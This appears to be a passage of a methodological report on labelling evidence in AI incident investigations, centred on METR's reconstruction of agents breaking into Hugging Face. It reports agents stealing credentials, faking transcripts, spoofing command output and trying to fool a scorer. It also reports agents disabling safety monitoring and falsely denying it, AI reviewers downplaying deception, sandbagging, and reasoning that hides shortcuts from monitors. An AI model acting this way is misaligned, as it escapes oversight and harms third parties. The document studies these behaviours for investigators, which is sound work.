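METR left out one passage in which an agent reasoned about whether a plan would work. The passage was not among the thirty that METR had chosen to print in full, and METR was so unsure how to interpret it that a paraphrase would have given a false sense of precision. METR wrote only that the agent seemed uncertain. This was a good decision, because a fluent sentence in curly braces would have looked just like the paraphrases METR was confident about. For a less uncertain passage, METR printed a paraphrase and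 added a footnote with a different interpretation.

### Summaries written by AI analysts

Nobody could have read all the transcripts. Many were several million tokens (words or parts of words) long. A person would need roughly 50 hours to read one million tokens, so reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take over 30 working years. METR therefore relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided for free.

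A typical finding began with one agent searching every context window for a type of behavior, such as deceiving humans. It listed relevant passages, each with an explanation and a score from 1 to 5. Another agent read the highest-scoring passages and some random ones, looked at parts of the transcripts, and wrote a report. METR's staff then read some of these reports and checked some of the passages. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators didn't have time to read or use much of the output from three of the twelve searches.

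Each stage can introduce errors. METR reports that one agent missed a large amount of data while making a draft chart, and that nobody noticed for some time. Another agent described differences between two sets of transcripts that it had made up. The search for agents that had considered warning humans returned 10 results, of which METR thinks 3 to 6 were real. METR could remove false positives by reading the results, but examples that a search missed were much harder to find.

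The investigators also mistook "PHASEONE", a term that appeared in many messages, for a phase of a large project. On their third visit, they had enough transcripts to trace messages to the agents that wrote them, and they learned that PHASEONE was usually the name of an agent, which had named itself after its benchmark task. One wrong assumption like this can badly distort a summary, since an agent giving orders would look like a stage in a plan.

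More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with an innocent-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst, which METR asked to review the case, suggested that the first may have overstated the concern because other agents had approved the change.

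METR has no specific evidence that either analyst played down the deception on purpose. But the second opinion was a weaker check than it seemed. If two reviewers each miss 20% of deceptive acts, they will both miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but could both miss the full 20% if they tend to miss the same acts. Two copies of one model are likely to miss many of the same acts, and this model had also taken part in the attack.

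The same weakness affects one of METR's main findings, that agents only rarely seemed motivated to hide their actions from humans. An AI analyst reached this conclusion after searching the transcripts. The impression METR got from OpenAI's researchers supports it slightly. But METR says it can't rule out much stronger examples, and the AI analysts had a known tendency to describe deception too charitably. It is therefore fair to say that METR found little evidence of such motivation, but not that it was rare.

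METR sometimes could no longer check the original material. It lost track of which agent had written one passage, and thinks the passage may have come from a different project. It added some stories after leaving OpenAI's offices. In one of these, an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and posted them for others. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that an agent found 14 that day. The two accounts may count the same event differently, or they may describe separate events. Neither report has enough information to determine which, so an assessor who combines the timelines should keep both numbers.

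Other accounts of the attack don't provide a check free of AI summaries. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct events from a log of more than 17,000 actions (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). METR in turn relied on Hugging Face's and OpenAI's timelines for some technical details.

Using AI analysts was still the right choice. Without them, three people would have read a tiny fraction of the material and would probably have missed the large projects that connected hundreds of agents. METR believes that a human researcher with enough time would have made fewer errors, but it had only six days. With little extra work, it could have marked whether a person had checked each story in the report against the transcript or whether the story came only from an AI summary. The report does this in footnotes for some stories, but not all.

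### Slow motion, animation and perceived intent

Research on courtroom evidence suggests that a reconstruction can change people's judgments even if every fact in it is correct. Much of this research concerns slow-motion video. In *Slow motion increases perceived intent* (2016), Caruso, Burns and Converse showed people real footage of a killing or of violent contact in American football. In four experiments with 1,610 participants, those who watched in slow motion tended to see the action as more intentional than those who watched at normal speed.

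The difference could matter a great deal in court. According to VICE News, simulated 12-person juries that had seen the slow version were four times as likely to begin their deliberations ready to convict. A much smaller change in each juror's chance of favoring conviction can produce a ratio like that. If each juror independently has a 76% chance, all 12 will favor conviction about 4% of the time. At 85%, they will do so about 14% of the time.

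Slow motion has this effect partly because it makes people feel that the person in the video had more time to think. Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* notes that this feeling persisted even among viewers who knew how much time had passed. Caruso and colleagues ran another four experiments, with 2,737 participants, in which some people saw the video at both speeds. This reduced the bias, but Medical Xpress (2016) reports that they were still just under twice as likely to vote for first-degree murder as those who saw only normal speed.

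Later findings differ on how general the effect is. In *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, Mather and Breivik (2020) tested 80 elite English football officials on 60 incidents. Each official saw some incidents twice at normal speed, some twice at quarter speed, and some once at each speed. The officials judged 53.8% of the contacts deliberate in slow motion and 56.3% at normal speed. This difference could be due to chance, and it is in the opposite direction to the earlier finding. Slow motion did affect their decisions, making incidents that had earned a yellow card look less serious and those that had earned a red card look more serious.

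The officials were experts, whereas the earlier football experiment used a single clip and people recruited online, so expertise may protect against the bias. But the slow and normal clips differed in context as well as speed. Every clip lasted six seconds, so the slow version showed only a second and a half of play, while the normal version included the build-up. The study therefore tested slow motion with less context, as officials would usually see it, and not slow motion alone.

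Another study of referees, *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, found that slow motion raised the odds of a more severe penalty, most clearly for hard tackles. *Speed and contextual information of a crime-related video bias* (2024) varied a video's speed and the wording of its description, with 300 participants divided among five speeds. Speed and wording both affected judgments of responsibility. Participants attributed the most criminal intent when the description used "hit", and less when it used "harm" or "kill". Assessors should therefore word captions for charts and transcripts carefully, because a caption may influence readers as much as the evidence does.

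Computer animations add another risk, since the animator has to decide what happened. Kassin and Dunn tested this in *Computer-Animated Displays and the Jury* (1997). Mock jurors watched a trial about a man who had fallen to his death from a building, and decided whether he had slipped or jumped. In some versions the body had landed 5–10 feet from the building, and in others 20–25 feet, which fits a jump better. Some jurors only heard testimony about the distance, and others also saw an animation. A neutral animation helped jurors reach conclusions that matched the physical evidence, but an animation of one side's theory of the fall made them more likely to contradict it.

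There is less research on other formats. *3D forensic science*, a review of 3D imaging and printing in criminal cases, found little published research on how these affect ordinary people's understanding of expert testimony, and called for considerably more.

None of these experiments used AI transcripts, so the size of the effects may not carry over. But a report could easily imply more deliberation than there was, for example by spending a page on a choice that an agent made in two seconds or by turning a few fragments of reasoning into a careful paragraph. Stating the true duration should help, although the slow-motion experiments suggest it won't be enough on its own. A timeline that labels a step "agent hides evidence" instead of the neutral "agent deletes file" has the same flaw as the partisan animations, because it presents a disputed explanation as part of the record.

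### How to label each kind of reconstruction

An assessor can label a reconstruction as observed only in the sense that they observed what it contains. Any claim that it matches the original is an inference, so the label should name the reconstruction method and the main way that method could fail.

| Reconstruction | What to label as inferred | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated time | When the action happened | A margin of error for that part of the transcript, and the nearest known time |
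| Rebuilt database | How many messages agents posted | Whether it includes failed posts or duplicates, and the count from the original |
| Paraphrase | What the agent meant | A mark on every paraphrase, a reference to the original passage, and who wrote the paraphrase |
| AI summary | What happened in the transcript | Which model wrote it, and whether a person checked the original |

The error margin for an estimated time should come from the part of the transcript in question. "Within five minutes in 99.8% of tests" is misleading when applied to an action that happened two hours from any known time. If a claim is about which agent acted first, the assessor should state the gap between the two estimated times, or use a record of one agent reading the other's message.

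Charts of a rebuilt database should name the unit precisely. The axis label "messages written or attempted" is clumsier than "messages", but it prevents the most likely misreading. Assessors should also ask for the original whenever they receive a reconstruction. On its first visit, METR began with a reconstructed set of about 150,000 board entries, and received the full 1.2 million only after asking for broader data.

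When an assessor paraphrases an original they have read, the claim that the agent wrote something to that effect is observed, but the exact wording isn't, so no conclusion should depend on a particular word in the paraphrase. Someone who quotes the passage may drop the curly braces that mark it as a paraphrase, so it's safer to write "The agent reasoned, in our paraphrase, that ...". If the assessor can't decide between two meanings, it's better to give both or leave the passage out.

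The label for a finding from an AI summary depends on whose model wrote the summary. If the assessor's own AI analyst read the transcript, the finding is inferred. If the developer's model wrote the summary and the assessor never saw the transcript, the finding is reported, like any other statement from the developer. In either case, a second summary by the same model shouldn't count as confirmation. It's better to have a person read the most important passages, including some that the model classified as harmless.

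In the invented incident, suppose the assessor had to estimate when the agent deleted the log file, and the company supplied only a model-written summary of the agent's reasoning. The report might read:

> The transcript shows that the agent deleted the log. We estimate this happened at 14:02, give or take five minutes. The company gave us an AI-written summary in which the agent describes the log as a leftover file. We have not seen the reasoning itself.

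## Claims about why a model did something

In the invented incident, the assessor still doesn't know why the agent deleted the log file. The sentence "The agent deleted the log to hide an error, because training had rewarded it for appearing to succeed" makes claims about an action, an aim and a cause in training, and each needs its own evidence. If the assessor learned the aim from the agent's chain of thought, the explanation also relies on a claim about what the agent wrote there.

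### Action, written reasoning, aim and cause

| Layer | Example from the Hugging Face attack | Usual status |
|---|---|---|
| What the model did | An agent posted working Hugging Face credentials to the message board | Observed |
| What its chain of thought contains | An agent wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." | Observed, as text |
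| What it was aiming at | The agents wanted to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked | Inferred if the evidence favors this over rival aims, otherwise hypothesized |
| What in training produced the aim | Training had rewarded elaborate cheating | Hypothesized, often with reported premises |

Even a claim about what a model did can be wrong. METR describes a test in which an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused. The transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST" and no pause, because the agent had set up a background process that swapped in a different command. An assessor has observed that the transcript lists the original command, but would be wrong to conclude that the command ran.

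The second layer is observed only as text, so we are inferring that the agent knew the attack was out of scope, though the inference is fairly safe here. METR found that agents often described what they were doing as unintended, and found none that concluded the attack was an intended part of the task.

In the third layer, an aim is the outcome that a model's actions were directed at. If the agent in the invented incident was trying to free disk space, it would probably have left the log alone had the disk been half empty. An assessor can test a claim like this without deciding whether the agent has feelings or wants things the way a person does.

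Outside assessors have the least evidence in the fourth layer, because the developer holds the training records. They can be confident about a model's aim and still not know what caused it.

### Would a rival explanation predict the same evidence?

To tell whether the evidence favors an explanation, an assessor can ask how much more probable the evidence would be if the explanation were true than if its rival were. This number is the likelihood ratio:

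likelihood ratio = P(evidence | explanation) ÷ P(evidence | rival)

Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the evidence does not help choose between the two explanations, even if it is accurate.

Consider a test that gives a model an opportunity to misbehave. The model behaves well. The assessor started out 90% sure that the model was aligned, meaning that it has the aims its developer intended. The other 10% was split evenly between a deceptive model that doesn't notice it is being tested and one that does. All the numbers here are invented:

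| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of a clean result | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90% | 98% | 93.4% |
| Deceptive, unaware of the test | 5% | 30% | 1.6% |
| Deceptive, aware of the test | 5% | 95% | 5.0% |

The test distinguishes an aligned model from the unaware one well, with a likelihood ratio of 98/30, or about 3.3. For the aware one, the ratio is 98/95, or about 1.03, and the probability of that explanation hasn't changed. The assessor can infer that the model probably isn't deceptive in the way this test would catch. The 93.4% for "aligned" comes almost entirely from the assessor's starting assumption.

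Repeating the same kind of test adds little evidence. Twenty clean results would give a likelihood ratio of only about 1.9 against the aware model, and the ratio would be lower if a model that recognizes one test also recognizes the others. Changing the test helps more. If a more realistic setup reduced the aware model's chance of a clean result from 95% to 50%, one clean result would be slightly stronger evidence than those twenty.

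The same question applies to an entire system card. A developer might test successive versions of a model, keep training while the tests fail, and release the first version that passes. The released version is then certain to have passed, whether it is aligned, has learned to behave well only in situations like the tested ones, or is deceptive and good at spotting tests. The system card could look much the same in all three cases, so a long list of clean results may be very weak evidence of which kind of model the developer has released.

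One reasonable reply is that a deceptive model's earlier, less capable versions would also have had to avoid getting caught, so finding no deception across versions is better evidence than finding none in the final one. This argument holds only if somebody tested those versions and reported the results. The other reply is that the model isn't capable of deceiving successfully, in which case its aims matter less.

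### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind used the second reply in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. Causing such harm would require both the stealth of a top human expert and basic situational awareness, which includes knowing when the model is being tested. DeepMind argued from test results that the model lacked at least one of these.

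In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) applied the likelihood question to those results. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the review and had little contact with DeepMind. For each claim, they asked whether the evidence would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false, and chose one of five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

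They found moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak confirmation that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. For situational awareness, too, confirmation was moderate for the narrow claim and weak for the broad one. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A model that can't do a task and one that is hiding that it can will both fail, so failure alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The safety case was supposed to avoid questions about the model's aims, but the possibility of sandbagging raises them again.

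Barrett and colleagues chose not to publish numerical ratios because the probabilities would have been highly subjective, the test results overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to real use. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence valued the process because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but they didn't find the outputs directly useful. So the question is worth asking even when nobody trusts the number, and an assessor who gives a number should show the probabilities behind it.

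The reviewers also found a wrong label in DeepMind's safety case. The premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm should have been labeled as an assumption, but the safety case labels the supporting evidence "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no formal threat modeling and no worked examples, just a short paragraph comparing AI systems to employees. They also found counterexamples, including a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. It sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million, with no stealth involved.

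### When written reasoning is evidence of motive

A chain of thought is usually the most direct evidence assessors have of a model's aims. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the model needed to write the text to do what it did, and on how training affected the text.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. So if Claude's reasoning doesn't mention a hint, that is only weak evidence that Claude didn't use it. The reasoning would omit the hint about 75% of the time if Claude used it and close to 100% of the time if it didn't, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

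However, a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, distinguish reasoning text that rationalizes an answer from text that is part of the computation. When a task was too hard to complete without written steps, the models they tested could conceal their actions only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people. The chains of thought from the Hugging Face attack should therefore be good evidence of how the agents planned the break-in, which took many difficult steps. They are weaker evidence of why an agent joined, since joining took no calculation.

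Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to that reasoning. The number of openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like a big improvement to anyone who monitored only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

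By these figures, the penalty made a model's silence about shortcuts much weaker evidence that it hadn't taken one. If a model that takes no shortcut never writes about taking one, then before the penalty, silence was about 9 times as probable without a shortcut as with one (1 ÷ 0.112). Afterwards, it was only about 2.7 times as probable (1 ÷ 0.364). Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning. The episode also shows why METR's question to Anthropic about training pressure on the chain of thought mattered so much.

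When a model explicitly states a bad aim, that is usually stronger evidence of the aim than silence is of a good one. The agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote about faking their transcripts, although anyone with the full transcript could read those plans. METR isn't sure why the agents tampered with records of their actions but seemed uninterested in changing their reasoning. One hypothesis is that they learned to ignore that scorers could read their chains of thought, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on them. Another is that they got the idea from reading about how such scorers work. But an aligned model would have had little reason to write such plans, and a deceptive model trying to fool human readers would have left them out.

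Readers can still misread an explicit statement. Much of the agents' reasoning lists options, often starting with "Could". One agent considered using email credentials from a hacked system to write to the owner of a private dataset. It asked for consent on the message board, another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. If an assessor quoted only the first thought, readers would attribute to the agent a plan it never carried out.

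A word can also leave it unclear whom an agent meant to deceive. In METR's paraphrase, one agent planned to load its code in a way that would be "less suspicious". METR gives two readings of this. It might be evidence that the agent was hiding from people, but an AI analyst that checked the context thought the agent was trying to get past an automated filter for malicious-looking content.

Ideally, then, an assessor who infers an aim from written reasoning should be able to point to text, written before the action, that predicts something a rival aim would not. The text should be raw, because a paraphrase or AI summary adds another inference. The evidence about agents that volunteered to risk their own runs meets this standard fairly well. Agent 53927 accepted a dangerous experiment that would give the others information and announced it on the board. An agent concerned only with its own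 score would have been much less likely to do this. Agent 53927 never reported back, and its transcript ends right after the experiment.

### How the motive for the Hugging Face attack changed

OpenAI (2026) gave a motive for the attack in its first account, on July 21. It wrote that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions from its production database, and that "all evidence suggests" they were "hyperfocused on finding a solution". OpenAI described its findings as preliminary and said the models had inferred that Hugging Face *potentially* hosted solutions. Fortune (2026) left out "potentially" and reported that the models "correctly surmised" that the solutions were there.

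About a week later, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* stated without qualification that the goal was to steal test solutions. A blog post, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, was more careful, calling the companies' claims "reasonable interpretations of the action sequence" and adding that they didn't prove a human-like motive.

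On August 26, METR gave a different main motive. Each ExploitGym task hides a piece of data called a flag, which an agent submits to prove that it broke into the program. Within hours of the message board's creation on July 8, agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could calculate the right one for any task. They didn't find working Hugging Face credentials until July 10, when they already had little need to steal flags.

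But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and fail them for getting a flag in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the benchmark never checked the transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

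That mistaken belief is a good reason to be cautious about inferring a motive from what an action could achieve. Someone who knew how OpenAI's scorer worked and that the agents had the flags would have concluded that the agents had nothing to gain from information about the scorer. The assessor needs to know what the agents believed, which in this case was in the chains of thought and on the message board.

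In July, an outside assessor should have labeled OpenAI's conclusion that the agents wanted solutions as "reported" and the motive itself as "hypothesized". The break-in and the search for ExploitGym data were about equally probable under either motive, so they couldn't support an inference about which one the agents had. OpenAI's phrase "all evidence suggests" expresses confidence, but its post didn't mention any rival explanation or any evidence against one.

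The corrected account deserves some caution too. METR had AI analysts tag the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. They tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts, so at least 86 had both tags. When asked for each agent's primary motive, an analyst chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. METR didn't have time to check these results carefully, and it notes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

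The analysts also tagged 25 of the 100 agents as following an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something worth sharing. The claim "Most of these agents were mainly after information about the scorer" is therefore an inference that deserves moderate confidence at best. "The agents attacked to learn about the scorer" is too simple for 700 agents, although it is closer to the truth than the July version.

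OpenAI's own reports of August 26 only partly adopt the explanation that most agents already had the correct flag and kept going because of a check they imagined. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes this explanation but still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. The longer technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. These statements can be reconciled if "solution" means a working method of attack rather than the flag, since an agent with a method might have been able to stage a legitimate-looking success, but neither report states this.

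Platformer's columnist corrected himself in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, telling readers that he had been repeating the wrong motive since the attack, based on the information he had at the time. He could have avoided the correction by attributing the claim about motive to OpenAI and calling it unconfirmed.

### How developers explain their own agents' behavior

The attack's causes in training are even less certain than its motive. OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found that attempts to probe the environment for hidden files, evaluation code and system settings had increased during a run that contributed to its research model. One agent, assigned to recreate a software package, exploited a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward. OpenAI wrote that such rewards "may have contributed" to the later behavior.

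That wording is appropriately cautious for a hypothesis. For outsiders, the increase is reported rather than observed, and it could also be expected if the model had simply become better at finding flaws. OpenAI was a bit less cautious about the agents' unauthorized messages, which it believes began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. A researcher suggested a similar explanation to METR, but the question was outside METR's scope.

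OpenAI has better evidence that unsolvable tasks played a part. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Such a large difference is hard to dismiss as chance.

It doesn't show that frustration with an impossible task drove agents to the board, though. An agent that solves its task stops, while one that can't may run for days and have far more time to discover the board. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the longer they ran. To separate the two explanations, somebody would have to run agents on solvable and unsolvable tasks for the same length of time.

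In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published accounts of further misbehavior and explained it in different ways. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), covered two cases in which OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation, thereby labeling its claim about the third layer as a hypothesis.

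The word "benign" is still open to question, because over-persistence would explain why an agent removed an obstacle to its task but doesn't obviously explain a false denial afterwards. Such a denial is at least as likely if the agent was concealing what it had done. The agent may also have lost track of its earlier actions and answered wrongly without intending to deceive. Comparing the denial with the logs is enough to establish that it was false, but calling it a "lie" is a claim about the agent's aim.

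Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that in most of the cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anyone with the transcripts could check this description of conduct, so it is a safer statement than "benign over-persistence", but it explains less. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. How worrying this is depends greatly on whether the model took the site for part of a test or knew it was real, and "worked around a restriction" fits both. Anthropic called the impact of the incidents minimal, which describes their consequences and is not a finding about the model's aims.

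### What would turn a hypothesis into an inference

In July 2026, METR proposed that independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the most serious incidents. As The Decoder reports, they would look for the motives behind the misbehavior, whether particular training runs had reinforced it, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. A full investigation could take weeks or months. The Hugging Face investigation met some of METR's conditions but not the ones that matter most for motive and cause:

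| What METR asked for | Availability in the Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Complete transcripts or environments | Mostly available: about 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Available: nine researchers |
| Running the models involved | Unavailable for the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Reproducing the behavior in similar situations | Unavailable for that model |
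| Searching the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Removing parts of the training data to see what changes ("ablation") | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the attack, and METR was told that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant that nobody could rerun the agents with a note that the scorer checks only the flag. If they had then submitted their flags and stopped, the scorer motive would have become a solid inference, whereas further attacks on Hugging Face would have cast serious doubt on it.

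After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall by a factor of over 100 with the system prompt and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. This is evidence that these conditions affect the model's behavior. But OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so the result doesn't show which one was responsible, or what the agents in the original attack were trying to achieve.

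The invented incident is small enough for an assessor to do this properly. Suppose the company lets the assessor rerun the agent 50 times in each of three setups, all with plenty of free disk space:

| Did an earlier command fail? | Does the log record the failure? | Runs in which the agent deleted the log |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 3 of 50 |
| Yes | No | 4 of 50 |
| Yes | Yes | 31 of 50 |

If the agent deleted logs to free space or mistook them for its own leftover files, the three counts should be about the same. Instead, deletions are common only when the log contains evidence of a failure. The assessor can therefore label "the agent tends to delete records of its own failures" as inferred. The claim that this tendency explains the deletion in the original run is also an inference, but a slightly weaker one, because the disk may have been nearly full that day. Any explanation of why the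 agent has this tendency is still a hypothesis. To test one, the assessor would need to search the training data for runs in which deleting a log earned a reward, and ideally see what a model trained without those runs does.

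## Whether different assessors give a claim the same label

Another assessor might look at the same 150 reruns of the coding agent and still call its motive a hypothesis. If a claim's label depends on who applied it, readers learn little about the claim from the label. They can't detect this from one report, because a single assessor's labels may look consistent. Somebody else has to label the same claims independently and compare the results.

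### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two assessors each label the same 100 claims, and each labels 50 "observed", 30 "reported" and 20 "inferred". They agree on 70 claims, but they would agree on some even if they assigned the labels at random in those proportions. Both would choose "observed" for 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the claims, "reported" for 9% and "inferred" for 4%, so they would agree on 38% by chance.

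Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much of the remaining 62% they achieved. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.70 − 0.38) ÷ (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Researchers often call 0.21–0.40 "fair", 0.41–0.60 "moderate" and 0.61–0.80 "substantial", though these cut-offs are only a convention. With 100 claims, the 95% interval around a kappa of 0.52 is about 0.37 to 0.66, which overlaps all three ranges.

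Kappa doesn't show which labels the assessors confused. Both of these patterns give 0.52:

| Labels chosen | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Both observed | 45 | 40 |
| Both reported | 17 | 20 |
| Both inferred | 8 | 10 |
| One observed, one reported | 6 | 10 |
| One observed, one inferred | 4 | 10 |
| One reported, one inferred | 20 | 10 |

In pattern A, a better rule for separating "reported" from "inferred" could remove most of the disagreement. Pattern A is also better for a reader who only wants to know whether a claim was observed, because assessors agree more on that question (kappa is 0.80, compared with 0.60 in pattern B).

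Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If both assessors label 90 of the 100 claims observed, five inferred and five hypothesized, chance agreement is 81.5%. Agreeing on 90 claims then gives a kappa of only about 0.46, lower than for agreeing on 70 claims in the example above. Kappa also doesn't measure whether the labels are right. Two assessors can agree perfectly while making the same mistake, such as marking every company statement as observed.

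### Scores against US intelligence standards

In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues tested how consistently people apply the standards in Directive 203. Fifteen people with experience marking essays scored 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. They used a slightly simplified version of ODNI's scoring guide, with eight criteria. One criterion is whether a report properly separates information from assumptions and judgments.

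The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which suits numerical scores better than kappa does. It is close to 1 if nearly all the variation in scores comes from differences between the reports, and close to 0 if it comes from the raters. For a single rater it was 0.37, which is poor by the usual standard, even though the raters had trained for two hours and seemed to share an understanding of the criteria. It was 0.61 for the average score of three raters and 0.90 for the average of all 15.

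Averaging ratings reduces error because raters' individual errors partly cancel out. Assessors can't average labels, since nothing lies halfway between "reported" and "hypothesized", but they can vote. If three assessors each have an independent 80% chance of choosing the right label, at least two will be right about 90% of the time. A vote won't correct a misunderstanding that all three share.

Poorly defined criteria greatly reduced agreement between raters. When Marcoci and colleagues dropped the criterion on visual information, three raters reached 0.76, almost the same as six raters using all eight criteria. Raters also complained that some criteria covered several things at once. One said that reports got credit under the guide for separating information even when they did it "very blatantly and not very well". Labels are likely to have the same problem, because a report can label every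 claim and still label many wrongly.

Most of the raters were unfamiliar with intelligence work, and the problems included all the information needed to solve them. Professionals might agree with each other more, but real reports are harder to judge.

Two earlier experiments by Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), reported in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, give some evidence that training helps. In the first, 41 postgraduates had about half an hour to read the scoring guide, and agreement for three raters was 0.29. In the second, 36 other students first scored a practice report in small groups and had to reach a consensus, which took up to 45 minutes. Agreement for three raters was 0.61.

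The improvement is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap widely, running from −0.33 to 0.65 without the practice and from −0.10 to 0.89 with it. The second experiment also reused only the 13 reports on which raters had agreed least, and agreement on those would probably have risen somewhat without any training. Practice made raters more consistent in judging how well a report expressed uncertainty and considered alternatives, but not in judging how well it separated information from assumptions and judgments, which is the criterion closest to the four labels.

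### How officers read the Admiralty Code

Two people can agree on a grade and still take it to mean different things. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked 37 US Army captains to imagine a report that their camp would be attacked the next day, and to give the probability of an attack for each grade the report might carry. For "possibly true", their answers ranged from 40% to 80%. Even for "confirmed by other sources", one officer answered 70% and another 100%.

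The officers agreed much better on the order of the grades. When they gave probabilities for 25 combinations of letter and digit, the average correlation between two officers' rankings was 0.89. Readers can use the code to judge fairly reliably which of two reports to trust more, but not how much to trust either. This is a good reason for assessors to state confidence as a number or a defined range.

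Officers are supposed to judge the source and the information separately, and this seems to be the hardest part of the code. Only 10 of the 37 officers treated the two grades as unrelated, while the rest expected good sources to get good grades for content. That expectation is reasonable, since reliable sources are right more often, but an officer who copies one grade to the other scale adds no information. In an Army field exercise that Samet describes, the six matching pairs, from A1 to F6, made up 87% of all grades, and B2 alone made up 74%. Two officers who each chose B2 that often would agree at least 55% of the time by chance.

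In a follow-up by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with their school's answer about 49% of the time when grading the information, and much less often when grading the source. A flow diagram that split the judgment into a series of simple questions made no difference, and splitting a judgment this way doesn't help if one of the questions is still vague.

### Agreement between raters using GRADE

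GRADE has been tested this way more often than the other systems, and the results vary widely. *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations* describes an early pilot in which 17 people graded the evidence on 12 medical questions. Agreement between them ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.82.

Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, help explain the spread. Pairs of experienced reviewers independently rated the evidence in three reviews of medical treatments:

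| Judgment | Bronchiolitis | Rotator cuff tears | Pain after hip fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | κ = 0.41 | 33% agreement | κ = 0.06 |
| Consistency | κ = 0.84 | κ = 0.37 | κ = 0.79 |
| Directness | 41% agreement | 100% agreement | 100% agreement |
| Precision | κ = 0.18 | κ = 0.19 | κ = 0.21 |
| Overall quality | κ = 0.44 | 58% agreement | κ = 0.18 |

The percentages replace kappa where at least one reviewer gave the same answer every time. In the bronchiolitis review, one reviewer rated everything direct, and the other disagreed in 59% of cases.

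Reviewers usually agreed about consistency when they could use *I*², a statistic that measures how much of the variation between studies goes beyond chance. They generally treated results as inconsistent when it was above 50% and consistent when it was below 20%. They disagreed more when nobody had combined the studies statistically. To judge precision, they needed to know the smallest effect that would matter to patients, and some areas of medicine have no accepted figure for this. The distinction between precise and imprecise was therefore the only one with low agreement in all three reviews.

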